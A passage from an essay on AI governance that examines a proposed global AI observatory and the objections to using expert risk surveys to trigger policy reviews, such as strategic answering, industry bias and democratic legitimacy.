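The observatory would keep a worldwide database of AI incidents and a registry of the systems that affect the most people. It would gather basic facts about spending and use, set up working groups on subjects such as jobs and health care, and draft model laws that governments could adapt. It would publish a yearly report with a "rolling program of predictions" about technologies likely to come into use in the next two or three years.

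That is a sensible period for predictions because people can check them while the same experts are still on the panel, but someone has to do the checking. The investor-run State of AI Report's *Predictions* page lists 69 graded forecasts, of which 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 did not. This is admirably open, but a count of correct forecasts means little without the probability attached to each one, since anyone can get a perfect record by predicting only obvious things.

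Mulgan and colleagues wanted the observatory to work much faster than the climate panel and to collect views from thousands of scientists and citizens. It would concentrate on facts and leave decisions to governments, which is somewhat at odds with the plan for it to draft model laws. Its member organisations would nominate contributors, as climate panel members do, and publish as much as possible about conflicts of interest. Carnegie Council's submission to the UN, *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023), suggested that an existing neutral organisation host the observatory, because creating a new global body would take time. It also insisted that companies should have no final say over standards or their enforcement.

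The observatory remains a proposal, but the UN Panel now produces a yearly report much like the one the observatory was supposed to write. The UN has no public incident database of the proposed kind, and the UN Panel doesn't publish regular predictions that readers can grade. Publishing such predictions would probably be the cheapest way to carry out part of the plan.

### Objections

Experts who know that a survey can force a review may start to choose their answers to trigger or prevent one. A researcher who wants to slow AI down could say 90 per cent, and a colleague with shares in an AI company could say zero. Counting how many members answer above the threshold limits this problem, because an extreme answer counts no more than a moderate one on the same side. A larger panel also helps. Another ECB survey grew from 30 panellists in 2021 to 75 in 2026, and the ECB (2026) notes that this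 reduces each person's influence. One person could move the mean of 75 answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for 30 answers. The organiser could also publish each member's answers under a permanent pseudonym, so that outsiders would notice someone who jumped from 2 to 60 per cent just before an important vote. These measures would not stop a large group that agreed to answer just above the threshold.

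Many of the people who know frontier models best are paid by the companies that build them. Industry colleagues could comment on drafts of *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) but had no vote or veto. A survey could use their knowledge in a similar way by publishing industry answers separately and leaving them out of the count that triggers a review. This would not deal with possible bias among professors who receive research grants from AI companies or hope to work for them. Experts funded by foundations that consider AI a grave threat may have the opposite bias.

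The organiser can partly address the worry about false precision by rounding the figures, printing the full range and requiring a change to last for two rounds before it counts, although journalists will probably still quote a single number. A trigger still needs an exact threshold, and a rule that starts a review at 34 per cent of the panel but not at 33 per cent is hard to defend. Adding a lower threshold that requires only a public explanation would soften this.

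Nobody elects the experts, so they should not decide how much danger a society accepts. A parliament could choose the questions and the threshold. It could require ministers to reconsider a policy when the results cross that threshold, but leave the conclusion to them. The organiser could also put the same questions to the public, as LEAP did when it asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62 per cent and the median member of the public put it at 35 per cent. A minister who acts on the experts' figure would have to persuade voters who see less danger.

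Whoever selects the panel would still have some power over what governments discuss. This matters more internationally, because several of the best-known surveys come from American organisations, and Kenya's government, for example, may not want their panels to set its agenda. If the UN ran the survey with experts from every region, more governments would accept the panel, but they would probably argue over each appointment.
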